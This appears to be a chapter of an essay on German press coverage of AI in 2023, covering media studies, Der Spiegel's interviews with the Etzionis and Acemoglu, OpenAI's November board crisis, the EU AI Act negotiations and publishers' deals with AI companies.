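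Brink and Grittmann collected 2,217 articles on AI that nine leading outlets, including Der Spiegel, published between the release of ChatGPT and the end of November 2023. They selected the articles that treated social inequality as a problem in connection with AI, about 600 or roughly 27 per cent. From these they chose similar and contrasting articles to read closely, until new ones added nothing further. Most of the criticism was about sexism and racism, while age, disability and poverty received little attention. People from business and politics were the most frequent voices overall, but criticism of discrimination came mainly from academics, activists, artists and civil-society groups. Because the study was about inequality, it gives no comparable figure for extinction, but the 27 per cent share suggests that the German press had not lost interest in present harms.

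A second study, *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026), examined who was quoted in 905 articles about text generators. The articles appeared in ten German titles, again including Der Spiegel, between November 2022 and April 2024. The researchers used software to find personal names, then classified everyone quoted by hand. Scientists and entrepreneurs appeared almost equally often. But when the researchers sorted speakers by expertise, people who develop AI products outnumbered both those who study how the technology works and those who assess its consequences. Readers who wanted to judge Hinton's claims about future machines thus heard relatively little from independent researchers who could have explained what existing machines could do. The study did not analyse what the speakers said about extinction.

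The nearest available figure for extinction covers Europe as a whole. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compares news coverage in six world regions and gives existential risks a share of 9.0 per cent in the European sample and 6.7 per cent in the North American one. The categories overlap, since the North American shares add up to more than 100 per cent. Media in Europe and the Middle East put the most emphasis on existential risk, but European media paid more attention to unsafe content (11.5 per cent) and cognitive risks (16.0 per cent).

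## OpenAI, Sam Altman and the EU AI Act

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that companies should need a licence for the most capable AI models. Two weeks later he signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Der Spiegel raised his appeal for government regulation with the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, an AI researcher, and neither was impressed.

### The Etzioni interview

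Alexander Demling talked with the two for about two hours in mid-May in the father's apartment in Washington. Amitai Etzioni, who was born in Cologne, died two weeks later at 94. The magazine printed the interview on 8 July in issue 28, probably the one with the "End of Truth" cover. Demling's *Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2023) ("Artificial Intelligence") is a Vietnamese translation of the whole conversation, and Grunberg quotes long passages in English.

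Oren Etzioni said he feared people, not the tool. He dismissed the idea of an AI plotting against humanity in a data centre as science fiction. When Demling mentioned Hinton's fears, Etzioni replied that intelligence and autonomy are different, and that we confuse them because humans have both. He said GPT-4 was somewhat intelligent but had no will of its own, and that how much autonomy to give it was a political question for people to decide.

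His father doubted that people were deciding anything. He thought they had lost control of technical and economic progress during the Industrial Revolution and had been trying to recover it ever since. He pointed out that an American drug company needs approval before it can sell a new medicine, but if a few young men in San Francisco invented a better way to produce fake news that night, everyone else would have to live with it. He didn't expect an international agreement to help much either, because even if China joined, Russia, Venezuela or Yemen might not.

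Oren and Amitai disagreed partly because they used "people" differently. Oren meant that humans give the machines their tasks, while Amitai meant that societies have no say in which machines companies build. Both can be true, and Oren nearly admitted this when he said that technology entrepreneurs such as Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk held this power rather than politicians.

They were nearly united on Altman. "This is just PR," said Amitai. Oren also thought a general AI law was the wrong approach, because a single law could hardly cover everything from chatbots to the control of nuclear weapons. He wanted legislators to adapt existing laws, such as those on copyright or drug research. Amitai objected to broad laws because he thought industry would take over the authorities meant to enforce them, as he believed the big American banks had done with their regulators. He also told Demling that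 nobody raised a hand when he asked audiences in Germany whether any company had ever sought their permission to pass on their data.

Oren wanted regulators to deal with applications, such as fake messages in Angela Merkel's voice, and to leave GPT-4 itself alone. But he also suggested requiring a watermark, a hidden mark in everything an AI system produces. He did not address the difficulty that the person sending a fake has no reason to add one, so the law would have to oblige whoever builds or runs the model.

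They agreed that fakes threatened elections, but Amitai went further and said AI would destroy the truth. Demling asked whether Donald Trump or ChatGPT was the liar more dangerous to democracy. Amitai chose Trump in the short term and AI in the long term. Oren thought a charismatic demagogue would remain more dangerous because ChatGPT's speeches were mediocre, but he worried that Trump could pay for a million small chatbots to campaign for him on social media. His remedies were the watermark and education. He had once believed a text message from a supposed colleague until the sender asked for Apple gift cards.

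Amitai wanted an international agreement requiring a human to make any irreversible decision about the most destructive offensive weapons, but he thought its chances were poor. Oren made an exception for defensive systems, even autonomous ones, because they protect hospitals and kindergartens. He could not understand the Google employees who had refused to work for the US military. The distinction between offensive and defensive weapons is less clear in practice, since a system that shoots down missiles also makes it safer for its owner to attack.

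The father was the more hopeful of the two about loneliness. He said that society leaves old people alone in nursing homes, and he would welcome a computer that told them it was glad to listen, even if the feeling was simulated, so he opposed simply banning AI. His remark about truth, taken alone, makes him seem more pessimistic than he was.

### Altman's tour of Europe

Soon after the interview, Altman travelled through France, Spain, Poland, Germany and Britain to meet leading politicians. He did not stop in Brussels, where legislators were working on the AI Act, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah (2023). The Technical University of Munich hosted his only public event in Germany, and the 1,100 seats were gone within half an hour, according to TUM (2023).

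On 24 May Altman said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that the company had no plans to leave. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) called this a U-turn. In June, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken important parts of the Act while Altman was publicly calling for global regulation. Perrigo's *OpenAI allegedly lobbied EU to avoid that its AI-powered tools be considered "high-risk"* (2023) summarises Time's report.

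Amitai Etzioni knew none of this in mid-May, but Spiegel readers could have known it by the time they read his verdict in July. The lobbying partly supports him. The rules Altman recommended in public were mostly for systems that did not exist yet, while his company resisted rules that would have cost it money soon. Altman may still have been sincere, since a person can want licences for future, more powerful systems and object to a European law about present ones.

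It is unknown how Der Spiegel reported the tour or Altman's removal in November. No article by the magazine on either has been found, probably because of its paywall.

### Acemoglu's case against imitation

A second Spiegel interview that summer discussed what technology companies should be building in more depth than the Etzionis had. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *Our Future Will Be Dystopian*, Benjamin Bidder spoke to Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shortly before the German edition of Acemoglu's book *Power and Progress* came out. The English version of the interview, Bidder's *Our Future Will Be Very Dystopian* (2023), was circulating by the beginning of September.

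Acemoglu blamed much of the trouble on the ambition to make machines imitate people, which he traced to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed testing whether a computer could pass for a human in conversation. Engineers with this goal, he argued, will build machines that do what people already do, and employers will use them to replace people. He preferred "machine usefulness", the idea from the early days of personal computing that a machine should be judged by what it enables people to do.

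He supported this with examples from history. Medieval windmills raised output, but landowners and the church controlled them, and peasants gained little. British factory workers were very badly paid at first. In the United States, where skilled labour was scarce, engineers used standardised parts and designed machines that unskilled workers could operate, which raised their productivity and wages.

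Only the American example supports the case against imitation. The windmill did not imitate anybody, and the peasants' problem was that someone else owned it. That supports changing who controls the technology, as some of Acemoglu's proposals would, such as breaking up Google and Facebook. His point about taxes bears more directly on the choice between helping workers and replacing them. In the United States, he said, the average tax on labour had stayed at 25 per cent, while the effective tax on equipment and software had fallen from 15 to 5 per cent in 30 years. A company therefore has a reason to choose a program over an employee even if both do the job equally well.

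Bidder objected that average incomes in the West had never been higher. Acemoglu answered that the real earnings of Americans without a college degree had been falling by about half a percentage point a year for 40 years, which adds up to a loss of roughly 18 per cent. He expected AI to make this worse on its current path. Oren Etzioni had rightly reminded his father that technology lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. The best reply is also Acemoglu's earnings figure, which shows that a large group can fall behind while the average rises.

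The distinction between imitating and helping is harder to apply to language models than to factory machines. A company can use the same chatbot to replace half its customer-service staff or to help new employees answer difficult questions. Acemoglu thought AI could be very useful to knowledge workers and did not say it must end badly. He said the future would be dystopian if societies made a large part of the working population irrelevant, a condition the headline omits.

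### Five days in November

OpenAI had an unusual structure that was supposed to keep commercial interests in check. A non-profit controlled the company that sold ChatGPT, and the non-profit's board had a duty to the public rather than to investors. On 16 November 2023 the board voted to remove Altman. The next day he joined a video call from a hotel in Las Vegas, expecting to talk to the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and found the three independent directors there too. *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times reconstruction reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes the call.

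*Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (Tsai, 2023) quotes the board's public statement that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board gave no examples, so journalists looked for causes. Reuters reported on Q*, a research project that could apparently do basic mathematics and that some people thought was a step towards human-level AI. Others pointed to a quarrel between Altman and the director Helen Toner, who had written a paper that he thought was too critical of OpenAI and too kind to its competitor Anthropic. By the end of the month, Columbia Journalism Review had reported that several sources doubted the Q* story.

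Meanwhile Microsoft, a major investor, offered Altman a job, and more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave. Altman returned as chief executive but did not rejoin the board, and three of the directors who had removed him stepped down.

Later accounts mostly support the board's one vague sentence. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who writes that Altman told the directors a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. He did not tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. They were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped to document his conduct and later signed the letter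 demanding his return, as Sutskever did.

The New Yorker later drew on about seventy pages of messages and personnel documents that Sutskever had compiled for the board. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* reports that the documents describe a pattern of alleged deception. Much of this evidence comes from people who had fallen out with Altman, some of whom later ran or founded competitors. But the complaints are specific, and none involves a secret breakthrough. The directors' immediate problem was that they did not believe what Altman told them, although the popular story of caution against speed was partly right, since two of the complaints concern safety checks.

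### The AI Act and the dispute over foundation models

Altman's removal came at an awkward moment for European governments that wanted AI companies to regulate themselves. Fortune's *Sam Altman's ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023), a Reuters report, quoted the view that Europe "cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders".

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its basic idea was to regulate systems according to what people use them for, with stricter rules where more can go wrong:

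| Risk level | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Facial-recognition databases built from pictures scraped off the internet | Ban |
| High | Software that ranks job applicants | Risk management, documentation and human oversight |
| Limited | Chatbots and deepfakes | Users must be able to learn that AI is involved |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No new duties |

ChatGPT did not fit this scheme, because the same model can write a birthday poem or assess a job application. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised the EU's legislators. The European Parliament responded in June 2023 by adding duties for foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many uses.

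In November Germany, France and Italy resisted. They proposed that developers of foundation models should commit themselves to codes of conduct and publish information about their models, at first without penalties. They argued that the law should regulate how the technology is used rather than the technology itself, which was also Oren Etzioni's position. They also had industrial reasons, since France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI.

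Supporters of binding rules replied that a small firm building a recruitment tool on another company's model cannot inspect how that company trained the model. If the law covered only how models are used, the small firm would be responsible for faults it could not see or repair. This seems to me the stronger argument, at least for information and testing, which only the model's developer can provide. OpenAI's crisis lends it some support, because the non-profit board was a voluntary safeguard and gave way within five days when employees and a large investor opposed it. But the crisis gives little indication of which binding rules would work better.

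The dispute threatened the timetable. Negotiators were already in the trilogue, the final talks between the Parliament, the member states and the Commission, and the Commission wanted a result before the 2024 European elections, according to an article reposted by AIPressRoom.

The agreement of 8 December imposed binding duties on all developers of what the final text calls general-purpose AI models. They must document their models, publish a summary of the training material and have a policy for respecting copyright, though some of the rules are lighter for openly available models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also, among other things, test them for dangerous behaviour, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The three governments did not get self-regulation, but companies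 can still use codes of practice to show that they comply. Which side Der Spiegel favoured, if either, is not known.

The European Parliament passed the Act in March 2024, and it entered into force that August. Its bans have applied since February 2025. Courthouse News' *OpenAI's Altman warns EU regulation may hold Europe back* (2025) reported that Altman, speaking in Berlin that month, suggested European regulation could hold back AI but promised that OpenAI would obey it. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers was due to begin a year later.

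The rules for high-risk systems in late 2026 are less certain. Most were originally due to apply from August 2026. But the EU was preparing an "omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws, which the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats, mentions in its collection of interviews on ChatGPT. The Commission presented the package in November 2025 and proposed delaying many of the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027. It is safer for anyone who has to comply to check the amended dates than to rely on the original ones.

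### Stolen books and the magazine's own business

The copyright clause matters to publishers such as Der Spiegel. On 17 July 2023 its website published "Künstliche Intelligenz: Maschinen, die geklaute Bücher lesen" ("Artificial Intelligence: Machines That Read Stolen Books"), a column by Stöcker, who had called for "robot laws" in March. Only the column's title, date and series are publicly available, so its argument is unknown. A week earlier, Pringle (2023) had reported in *Meta and OpenAI face lawsuits from comedian Sarah Silverman and authors* that the plaintiffs accused both companies of training AI on their work. The column may well have been about these lawsuits, though its catalogue entry doesn't confirm this.

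News publishers want to stop AI companies from taking their articles without paying, but they would also like those companies as customers. Axel Springer, the publisher of Bild, chose to make a deal with OpenAI on 13 December 2023, five days after the agreement on the AI Act. The deal let OpenAI use its journalism in ChatGPT's answers and for training, according to Axios' *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* (2023).

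The Spiegel group followed in July 2024 with a more limited agreement with Perplexity, whose chatbot answers questions by summarising search results and naming the sources. The group decides which articles to provide and receives a share of the advertising revenue earned with its content. It stressed that the articles would not be used to train a language model, as bluewin's *German news magazines cooperate with US AI search engine* (2024) reported. Christoph Zimmer, the group's head of product development, said that it had to experiment to find out what improved its journalism and what was "just a fascinating gimmick". The agreement brought in little money at first because Perplexity had yet to launch the advertisements, according to Albergotti's *Perplexity announces revenue sharing deal with publishers* (2024).

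In December 2025 Der Spiegel also joined a paid Google pilot programme. Google's *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* says the company is testing AI-written overviews of articles on participating publishers' Google News pages. Publishers risk losing traffic, as the title of PPC Land's *Google tests AI article summaries for select publishers amid traffic concerns* (2025) suggests, because a reader who is satisfied with the overview may never open the article. German publishers have also kept asking for protection. In October 2026 their associations joined Canadian ones in a campaign for better safeguards for journalism, as *Verlegerverbände schließen Bündnis gegen KI-Risiken* (2026) ("Publishers' Associations Form Alliance Against AI Risks") reported.

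Both agreements came later, so neither can have influenced what Der Spiegel wrote in 2023. But a publisher whose articles are useful as training material already stood to gain from strict copyright rules, and readers of Stöcker's column about stolen books had reason to keep that in mind, whatever he argued.
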